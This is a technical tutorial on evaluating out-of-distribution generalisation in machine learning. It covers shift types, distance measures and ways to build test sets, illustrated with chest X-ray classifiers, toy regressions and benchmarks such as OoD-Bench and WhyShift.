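# How to evaluate out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning: shift types, distance measures and testing protocols

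## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and what a test of it must settle

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep performing well when its inputs come from a different source than its training data. A hospital that buys software for reading chest X-rays depends on this ability, because the developers usually trained the software on images from other hospitals, with other scanners and other patients. The ability also matters when speech recognisers are used with new accents or driving systems in new cities. The standard test before release does not measure it, because the test data come from the same source as the training data.

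### Expected error under two distributions

A source of data can be described by a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input, such as a radiograph, and Y is its correct label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q the distribution behind the cases of interest. Data from P are in-distribution (ID), and data from Q are out-of-distribution (OOD) if Q differs from P. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents are ID for this program, while requests from ordinary users are OOD because they have more colloquial wording and different sentence lengths.

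A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how wrong a model's answer f(x) is when the correct label is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of a model is its average loss over everything a distribution can produce:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

R_Q(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Q

With the 0–1 loss, R is the error rate and accuracy is 1 − R. OOD generalisation concerns R_Q(f).

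The standard test estimates R_P(f) rather than R_Q(f). Developers shuffle a dataset before holding part of it back, so both parts follow P. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 10,000 held-out images. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so R_P(f) very probably lies between 9.4% and 10.6%. Ten times as many images would narrow that range to about 9.8% to 10.2%, but no number of held-out images would provide information about R_Q(f).

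In practice, developers split the data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and measure the finished model's performance on the test set. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) divided patients 70/10/20 among the three sets, so that no patient had images in more than one. They point out that all three sets still came from the same distribution. An OOD test needs a further test set, drawn from Q, that is not used to fit the model or choose its settings.

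### A chest X-ray classifier at a new hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on radiographs from a third system, the Indiana University network. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

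Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two training hospitals apart. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, both below the Indiana figure, which suggests that it was no worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could correctly identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. Knowing the hospital helps to predict pneumonia under P but not under Q, where every image comes from Indiana.

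Each hospital is a *domain*, a group of data with a common source or condition. Arjovsky and many others call this an "environment". Each domain has its own distribution and its own expected error, and P is a mixture of the training domains. The evaluator partly decides where one domain ends and another begins. For example, Mount Sinai could count as one domain or two, because a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on its wards from those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which made this possible.

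A neural network first turns the input x into a vector Φ(x), called the *representation*, and then turns that vector into an answer, so that f(x) = w(Φ(x)). The pneumonia network reduced an image of 224 by 224 pixels to fifteen numbers before its last step. Evaluators usually measure distances between datasets using these vectors, since two images can differ in most pixels and still have nearly the same representation. The vectors need not mainly reflect the disease, and in this study the hospital accounted for more of their variation than pneumonia did.

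Models moved between other hospitals have done both better and worse. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and tested each on all four. One network trained on a Spanish collection had an average AUC of 0.944 on held-out images from that collection, 0.814 on the NIH collection, 0.646 on one from Stanford and 0.578 on one from Boston. A model therefore has a different OOD accuracy for each Q. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the choice of network, but that may hold only for networks trained as theirs were. Their seven networks had AUCs between 0.475 and 0.741 when trained on the Boston collection and tested on the NIH one. For the same pair, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph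 classification* (2025) reports 0.783 for a network that started from DINOv3, a model pretrained on general images. Across the paper's five set-ups, external AUC was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points below internal AUC. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different sets of findings.

A model's score can even rise under shift. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) moved a network from NIH to Stanford and to two hospitals in Hanoi. Its AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, since panels of five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. R_Q(f) can therefore differ from R_P(f) because the labels differ in quality, with no change in how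 well the model reads an image. The result also depends on the choice of loss. With the decision thresholds set at NIH, the same network detected 42% of lung edema cases at NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford cases well.

### Generalising to unusual inputs and detecting them

OOD detection is a neighbouring field that uses the same vocabulary but has a different aim. A detector scores each input and flags those beyond a threshold as foreign to the training data. Evaluators measure how well the flags separate ID from OOD inputs. OOD generalisation instead requires a model to answer the foreign inputs correctly. A detector that flagged all 3,807 Indiana radiographs and nothing else would have been perfect at detection but would have given the Indiana doctors no readings.

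Flagging an input is clearly right when no available label fits, such as when a pneumonia classifier receives a photograph of a foot. Most detection research concerns such new classes, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Researchers disagree about inputs that look unfamiliar but still fit one of the available labels. Yang and colleagues accept that a high-risk medical system may reject anything that deviates from its training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats skin photographs with ink marks as inputs to flag, because the marks make classifiers less accurate even though they don't change the diagnosis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) often favours giving an answer instead,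 for example when images come from different hospitals.

Training for one aim can also harm the other. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a model to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks of new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on inputs whose appearance had changed while their labels stayed the same. A good detection score is therefore no evidence of generalisation, and a test of generalisation should contain only inputs that the model ought to answer.

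### Why no model generalises to every Q

Suppose all the pneumonia patients in the training data, and no others, have a cloudy patch on the lung, called an opacity, and the technicians happened to leave a metal marker in the corner of exactly those patients' images. A labelling rule based on the opacity and one based on the marker would then both fit the data perfectly.

| Radiograph | In the training data? | Rule A: look for the opacity | Rule B: look for the marker |
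|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Neither | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Opacity only | No | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| Marker only | No | Healthy | Pneumonia |

Held-out images from P also fall in the top two rows, so both rules score perfectly on a random split, and more data from P will never separate them. At a new hospital whose images all fall in the bottom two rows, each answer a model gives agrees with exactly one of the rules. Its error rate if A is true and its error rate if B is true therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If only a share β of the hospital's images falls in the bottom rows, the larger of the two error rates is still at least β/2. This holds for any model and any training method, because the training data are the same whichever rule is true.

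A doctor would choose rule A, but only because of medical knowledge that the training data do not contain. Every guarantee about OOD performance likewise depends on some assumption that the training data do not supply. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) show that for any training distribution there is a target distribution on which a model does worse after learning than if it had not learned at all. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, for one class of models, any predictor other than the true causal one can fail by an arbitrarily large margin if nothing limits how the data may change. According to *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), even a guarantee that tolerates some error requires assumptions that relate the region observed in training to the region tested.

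So an evaluator has to state the range of shifts the result should cover, as a family of distributions Q. Arjovsky scores a model by its worst case, the largest R_Q(f) in the family. An evaluator who knows how likely each Q is can use an average instead. Arjovsky concedes that one very hard domain can dominate the worst case and hide differences between models on all the others.

A small example from Arjovsky shows that the range of domains can determine which model is better. A quantity Y equals an input X₁ plus noise. A second input, X₂, equals βY plus noise, and β varies between domains. X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and the training data come from two domains, with β = 10 and β = 20. A least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from both relies heavily on X₂ and has a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses X₁ alone. The fit's error stays below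 0.3 for every β between 10 and 20, so it is the better model within that range. At β = −200, its error is about 277, while the predictor that uses X₁ alone still has an error of 1.

### What the available test data allow

How much an evaluator can learn about a given Q depends on the available data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations.

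With labelled test data, the evaluator can measure R_Q(f) directly and examine which cases went wrong and why. The main limit is sampling error, which can be substantial even in a large test set. The Indiana data included thousands of radiographs but only 39 with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

An evaluator may have test data without labels. Yu and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai that hospitals in Guangzhou are considering. Guangzhou has images but no diagnoses. The evaluator can compare the new images with the old ones and predict accuracy from the model's confidence, from a distance between the two sets of images or from how often separately trained models agree. Such a prediction needs an assumption about the labels, since images alone cannot show whether rule A or rule B holds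 in Guangzhou.

Without test data, an evaluator can examine only the model and its training data. They can compute the worst loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution P, or check whether the model relies on the same relations in every training domain. These results indicate which changes should be harmless, but they do not measure the model's accuracy at a hospital that nobody has sampled.

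The evaluator first states which shifts the model should withstand, whether in the inputs, in their relation to the labels or in the proportions of labels and groups, and which loss to measure. The next step is to choose test data that contain those shifts and measure how far they are from the training data. The evaluator then fixes the rules for comparing models, before seeing any OOD result, and decides which figures to report beside the average. If accuracy has dropped, the evaluator must find the cause. If labels are missing, the evaluator must also choose a method of estimating accuracy and state its assumptions.

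## Choosing which kind of shift to test

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in its scanners, in how many of its patients have pneumonia, or in what its doctors call pneumonia. A model that performs well under one of these differences may fail under another. The usual way to tell them apart starts from the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

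Probability theory offers two equivalent ways to write the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the kinds of shift by which of four terms change between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like.

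In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, so a classifier trained on earlier tweets to recognise positive opinions of a politician began to receive longer texts. A given text still expressed the same opinion. A good model therefore doesn't need to change its predictions, but its accuracy can still fall if Q contains more of the inputs it often gets wrong. Suppose it is right on 95% of short tweets and 80% of long ones, and the share of long tweets rises from 10% to 60%. Its overall accuracy drops from 93.5% to 86%, although its prediction for any given tweet is the same as before.

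In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the radiographs from Mount Sinai and NIH differed only in how many showed pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Suppose also that an opacity appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with an opacity then has pneumonia with probability 81% at Mount Sinai and 9% at NIH. As González and colleagues point out, label shift normally changes P(y|x) too.

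Under label shift, a good model should classify the same shares of sick and healthy patients correctly as before, because both shares depend only on P(x|y). Its predicted probabilities should be corrected by multiplying the odds of pneumonia by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. The new prevalence can be estimated from unlabelled data. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, González and colleagues moved the share of positive reviews by 50 percentage points. Counting a classifier's positive predictions missed the true share by about 17 points on average. A method that alternately updates the estimated share and the classifier's probabilities missed it by less than 3.

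The same shift can be both a covariate shift and a label shift. If no input can belong to both classes, making one class more common changes P(x) and P(y) but not P(y|x) or P(x|y). González and colleagues avoid this overlap by using the term "covariate shift" only when P(x|y) also changes.

In *concept shift*, the relation itself changes, so that both P(y|x) and P(x|y) differ. This happens if a company stops counting three-star reviews as positive: the same text now has a different correct label. No model that sees only the text can be right both before and after. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, put a number on this limit. Let t record whether a case belongs to the training or the test data. The mutual information I measures in bits how much t reveals about the data, and it splits into two parts:

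I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t|x)

The term I(x; t) is the amount of covariate shift and I(y; t|x) the amount of concept shift, a definition under which the changed P(y|x) of label shift also counts. For any model,

training error + test error ≥ I(y; t|x) / (1 − α),

where α is the smaller of the two datasets' shares of all cases, and each error is the divergence, in bits, between the true label probabilities and the model's. If the datasets are equally large and the correct label flips for a tenth of the inputs, the concept shift is 0.1 bits and the errors add up to at least 0.2. A low score under concept shift may therefore be no fault of the model, and the remedy usually includes new labels.

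### Subpopulation shift

In *subpopulation shift*, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, built an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair. One of their training sets has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, while the test set has 362 of each. If each group keeps its own distribution, a model keeps its error rate R_g within each group g, and only the weights change:

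R_Q(f) = Σ_g π_g R_g(f), where π_g is the share of group g in Q

A good model would do about equally well in every group, so changing the groups' proportions could not lower its overall performance much. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the labels.

The evaluator may not have labels for the groups. González and colleagues describe ecologists who sort plankton into broad classes, each containing several species. When one species multiplies, its class becomes more common and also looks different on average, so P(x|y) changes. If the ecologists had labelled the species, the same event would have been only label shift.

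### Familiar inputs in new proportions, and unseen inputs

The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the support of Q lies inside that of P, covariate shift only reweights inputs that the training data also contain:

R_Q(f) = E_P[ (Q(x)/P(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

An evaluator could estimate accuracy on a new mix with more 130-character tweets by taking held-out tweets from before 2017 and giving more weight to the long ones. This is impossible for 200-character tweets because P(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined and the old data contain no such tweets.

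Federici and colleagues note that P(y|x) is undefined for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Testing a model on such inputs therefore in effect tests its built-in assumptions.

The size of the unseen region also matters. A model can fill a small gap using the examples around it, but across a wide gap it must rely on an assumption about how the inputs relate to the output. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) withheld connected regions of input from 40 tabular regression datasets. They compared LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, with a model that adds up smooth curves over single features and pairs of features. The smooth model lost less accuracy in the withheld regions (p = 0.006), an advantage that presumably depends on the true relations also being smooth.

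An input can also combine familiar features in a new way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier trained mostly on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which then fails on cows on a sandy beach. Cows and sand both appear in the training data, but rarely together.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues proposed a second scheme, based on features rather than whole inputs. It separates features that determine the label, such as the shape of a cow, from those that do not, such as the background. Irrelevant features can cause problems in two ways. In *diversity shift*, a value of an irrelevant feature occurs in only one of the two distributions, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In *correlation shift*, the value occurs in both, but its link to the label changes. A feature with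 such a link is called *spurious*.

Let p and q be the training and test densities, S the set of values that occur in only one distribution and T the set that occur in both. The two quantities are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

and both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps values that are rare in either distribution from counting for much.

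In an example with two classes of digit images, half the images are red and half are green in both training and test. A red digit belongs to class 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the test, while the probabilities for a green digit are 0.9 and 0.1. For each colour, the square root in D_cor is 0.5 and the label probabilities differ by a total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 across the two classes. D_cor is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, and D_div is 0. If every test digit were blue instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0. On similar coloured digits, Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 when the link between colour and class was reversed, and a diversity shift of 0.93 when the test digits were blue.

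For their estimates they trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, and compared the densities of the features it had learned. Most benchmarks turned out to contain mainly one kind of shift:

| Dataset | What differs in the test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
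| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit class | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between sex and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs for the classes of ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

These figures are rough. The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, was 1.07 ± 0.80, above the theoretical maximum of 1. The high value for ImageNet-V2 is also surprising, since people can hardly tell its photographs from the originals.

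OoD-Bench assumes that the same rule assigns labels in both datasets and that P(y) does not change. Under these assumptions, P(y|x) is the same for complete inputs, so diversity and correlation shift are both covariate shifts. They differ when a model keeps only part of the input, so testing under correlation shift can show which part it has kept. In the digit example, P(class|colour) changes, so a model that represents only the colour faces a concept shift, while one that represents the shape does not.

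OoD-Bench assumes a fixed labelling rule, so it does not cover changes in the definition of the label. It also leaves out unseen values of the features that determine the label, because it requires every value of those features to occur in both datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues use "diversity shift" more broadly, for any unseen region of input where the process that generates the data is unchanged. By the definitions above, this is a special case of covariate shift, though they call it a generalisation.

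### A stable cause and an unstable effect

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how a spurious feature can mislead a model even when nothing about that feature itself has changed. Three quantities arise in order:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The value of σ² differs between environments. A least-squares regression can predict Y from X₁, X₂ or both.

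With X₁ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of X₁ and Y divided by the variance of X₁, which is σ²/σ² = 1. With X₂ alone, it is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), because Y has variance 2σ² and X₂ has variance 2σ² + 1. With both, the difference X₂ − X₁ consists of the noise in Y plus the noise in X₂. The best guess attributes a share σ²/(σ² + 1) of it to Y:

Ŷ = X₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)] (X₂ − X₁)

This gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1). Arjovsky and colleagues train in two environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A third one, with σ² = 0.1, can serve as the test:

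| Environment | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both: coefficient of X₁ | Both: coefficient of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 (training) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| σ² = 20 (training) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| σ² = 0.1 (test) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The coefficient stays constant only in the regression on X₁ alone. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which traces the example to Wright (1921), reaches the same result when each of the three quantities has its own noise level.

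Ordinary training nevertheless favours X₂. A fit to equal amounts of data from both training environments gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.94 and has a mean squared error of about 0.94. The predictor that uses X₁ alone has an error of 15 on the same data. In the test environment, the X₁ predictor does better, with an error of 0.1 compared with 0.88 for the pooled fit.

X₁ is the only predictor whose coefficient is consistent across environments, but its mean squared error equals σ², which ranges from 0.1 to 20 here. Yu and colleagues' description of X₁ as the only predictor that performs consistently is therefore true of its coefficient but not its accuracy. A model can rely on exactly the right feature and still do much worse in a noisier environment, so an evaluator who looks only for a constant error would wrongly reject such a model.

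### Matching the test to the property of interest

An evaluator usually starts with a property that the model ought to have, and then needs a shift that would expose its absence.

| Property | Shift that probes it | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to nuisance variation | Covariate shift in features irrelevant to the label | X-rays from a new scanner | Accuracy survives this change of appearance | Other scanners; use of spurious features that still work there |
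| Independence from spurious features | Correlation shift | Metal markers on healthy patients' X-rays | The model does not depend much on the marker | Spurious features that the test did not vary |
| Extrapolation beyond the training range | Unseen values of a feature that matters | Patients older than any in training | The learned relation works at those ages | How much further it holds |
| Recombination of known parts | New combinations of familiar features | Cows on a beach | The model handles the combinations tested | Parts it has never seen |
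| Stability over time | Later data, usually with several shifts at once | Training on 2010, testing on 2017 | Accuracy held over that interval | Later years; whether opposite changes cancelled out |
| Tolerance of new proportions | Label or subpopulation shift | As many blond men as blond women | Performance holds up at the new proportions | Groups absent from the test |

The same images can test more than one property. If a model misclassifies a cow on a beach, the cause could be the new combination or the sand, which is associated with other labels. Testing the model on cows against plain grey backgrounds would help to separate the two explanations.

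Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for OOD generalisation, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three by correlation shift. No method was consistently better than ordinary training on both groups. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues derived from the example above, scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a more realistic case of correlation shift, it scored 85.4%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. Many of the other differences were small, so the exact ranking of the methods means little, but the results support testing a method on both kinds of shift before calling it robust.

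### Which shifts occur in practice

Research on OOD generalisation has concentrated on covariate shift, but concept shift may do more damage in tables of census or traffic records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of tests called WhyShift from five such datasets. They examined 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and estimated how much of each loss came from concept shift. It accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs according to their results section, or 80% according to their introduction. For example, an income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of that loss to concept shift. The 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023),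 covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift remained the most common kind.

The percentages in the original study describe pairs with large losses, so they are little help in estimating how often P(x) changes harmlessly. Results also depend on which populations are compared. In five popular tabular benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. It did almost as well as the best model trained on the smallest group, so an evaluator who used only these benchmarks would learn little about concept shift.

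Liu and colleagues conjecture that unrecorded variables explain its frequency in tables. Let c be a variable missing from the data. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x)

and P(y|x) can change even if P(y|x, c) is the same everywhere. Suppose graduates earn more than $50,000 with probability 0.8 in high-wage districts and 0.3 in low-wage ones. If 70% of graduates in one region live in high-wage districts, 65% of its graduates pass the threshold. In a region where the share is 10%, only 35% do. To a model that sees education but not district, this is a concept shift. Adding a column for the district's wage level would turn it into a covariate shift, which a single model can handle.

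For images and text, Liu and colleagues expect covariate shift to dominate, because people usually assign the label from the same pixels or words that the model receives. They argue for this but don't measure it, and they make an exception for very noisy labels. Medical images can be such an exception. The labels of the Hanoi and NIH radiographs came from different procedures, so two identical images could have received different labels.

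Real shifts usually combine more than one type. When a model of traffic accidents moved from California to Oregon, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, with 60% of the loss due to concept shift and the rest to covariate shift. A model of public health insurance trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points by 2017, but only 13% of that loss came from concept shift. Some changes fit none of these categories. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies feature shifts, in which the set of available columns changes.

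Natural test data, such as records from the next hospital or the next year, therefore show the combined effect of the changes users will face, but not which change caused it. Artificial data can isolate one change, but that change may never occur alone in practice. For the pneumonia classifier, an evaluator could use X-rays from a new hospital to measure the overall effect and add a set in which only the metal markers have moved.

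## Building the test data

The evaluator now needs labelled examples that contain the chosen shift. Six methods are common, and the pneumonia classifier can illustrate all of them:

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a whole domain | Test on a hospital that supplied no training images | The changes are real and occur together | The result does not show which change mattered |
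| Split by time or place | Train on images up to 2023, test on 2024 | It imitates real use | One cut-off gives one result |
| Hold out a tail or cluster | Withhold all patients over 80 | It needs no new data | Other features change along with age |
| Corrupt existing inputs | Blur the held-out images | The labels stay valid and the severity is adjustable | The corruption may be unrealistic, or already common in the training data |
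| Collect a fresh set | Gather new NIH images by the original procedure | The examples are new | Small differences in procedure can change the difficulty |
| Generate data | Render artificial X-rays with markers in chosen places | The evaluator knows and controls every factor | The result depends on how realistic the generator is |

### Leave-one-domain-out

If the data come from several domains, each can serve as the test set in turn. This protocol is called *leave-one-domain-out*. With K domains, it works as follows:

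1. Assign every example to one domain. Keep examples that share an origin, such as the same patient, in the same domain, and remove duplicates that occur in more than one.
2. Set one domain aside. Divide the others at random into training, validation and ID test data.
3. Fit the model on the training data, including any preparatory step such as scaling the inputs, and choose its settings on the validation data.
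4. Measure the finished model on the ID test data and on the domain set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from scratch for each of the other domains.
6. Report all K scores, with their mean, standard deviation and minimum.

Developers usually don't release any of the K models, because they normally train the released model on all the domains. The scores therefore measure how well the training procedure generalises to a new domain.

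The standard deviation in step 6 is between domains. *DGSAM* (2025), which proposes a training method for image classifiers, reports it separately from the standard deviation between repeated runs, which reflects only the randomness of training. Results can differ greatly between domains. In *REVELIO* (2025), models estimated how demanding a task was for the person doing it. Leaving a memory task or either of two computer games out of the training data lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.09, but leaving out a driving application lowered it by 0.47 to 0.48, so the average drop would not represent any of the four.

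### How dataset identity leaks through a random split

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a random split can overstate the performance of a classifier that detects malicious prompts, which are texts meant to make a language model produce harmful content or obey an attacker. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and the data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17 to hold out.

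The AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts and tests on each fifth in turn, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. For classifiers built on three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two tests.

Under a random split, a classifier can score higher by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, just as the pneumonia network did by telling its two training hospitals apart. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. One can calculate from the datasets' sizes that always predicting the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Such a rule is feasible because the activations can be used to identify the dataset. A separate classifier did so with 89.1% accuracy from the raw activations and 96.6% from a sparser encoding of them. The rule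 does not work for a held-out dataset, because the training data do not show which label goes with it.

Datasets with both kinds of prompt also had large gaps. On one of them, jayavibhav, accuracy on test prompts was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it did not, although the two figures come from different samples. Dataset identity may explain only part of the gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap.

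The result also depends on what counts as a domain. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of openly harmful requests and closely resemble each other. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when training included no openly harmful requests. Holding out a single dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one remains in training. An audit found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts.

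Biologists had described the problem years earlier. In 2014, *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* warned that cross-validation estimates can be far from a classifier's performance on new data if the original dataset is not representative. In 2020, *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* used 18 clinical studies to compare ordinary cross-validation with leaving out one study at a time. Ordinary cross-validation scores fell substantially on studies the protocol had not used, while leave-one-study-out scores fell much less.

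For numerical predictions, R² can exaggerate the loss of accuracy. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values in the test data. *A Source-Aware and Physically Interpretable Data-Driven Framework* predicts the fracture energy of asphalt from published measurements. With several publications held out together, the mean R² was −0.9 and the typical error was 0.27 kJ/m². With one publication held out at a time, R² fell to −5.4, but the error rose only to 0.34 kJ/m². R² probably fell so far because values within a single publication vary little, which makes the denominator small. Evaluators should also report the error in its original units.

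### Splitting by time or place

A split by time puts everything before a cut-off date in the training set and everything later in the test set. It imitates real use, since a hospital can train only on past patients. The health-insurance model that lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017 was tested this way. Information can still leak across the cut-off, for instance if the same patient has images on both sides or if the developers scaled the inputs using averages over the whole period.

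When data is split by date, a single cut-off may fall before an unusual year. Evaluators can move the cut-off forward a year at a time, training up to 2021 and testing on 2022, then training up to 2022 and testing on 2023. In splits by place, neighbouring hospitals may share scanners, staff and patients, so holding out a whole region is a stricter test than holding out one hospital.

### Holding out a tail or a cluster

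An evaluator can create a particular shift by dividing an existing dataset along a measured characteristic. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) describes this with two functions. A characterisation function c turns each case s into a description c(s), such as a count or a vector. A splitting function f then assigns the case to the "seen" or "unseen" part based on that description. The model trains only on the seen part. Replacing c changes the kind of shift, and replacing f changes how much of the range the evaluator withholds.

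They applied the method to predicting where road users would go next in about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each of three benchmarks, 15% of the scenes were unseen, and a random split of the same size served as a control. The table gives the average change from seen to unseen scenes for five models. The position error is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predictions. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

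| Split | What c records | What f withholds | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (control) | Nothing | A random sample | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users that do not affect the car | The highest counts, with those road users deleted from the test scenes | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | How safety-critical the scene is for the car | The highest scores | +10.9% | +25.6% |
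| Environments | Shape of the road network | The most clearly separated clusters | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The control shows that splitting itself causes almost none of the loss. The safety-critical scenes produced the smallest rise in position error but the only rise in collisions. Collisions fell in BackgroundAgents, perhaps because the deletions left fewer road users to hit.

Withholding a tail also changes the seen part of the data, which can inflate the gap between seen and unseen error. In EgoSafeShift, the Wayformer model had a position error of 2.11 metres on seen scenes and 2.36 metres on unseen ones, a rise of 11.5%. Under the random split, its error was 2.31 metres in validation and 2.33 metres in the test. The unseen error was therefore close to the error under the random split, and the gap arose mostly because the seen scenes had become easier. It would help to train a second model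 on the same number of scenes, including part of the tail, and test both models on the rest of the tail. The difference between their errors would measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

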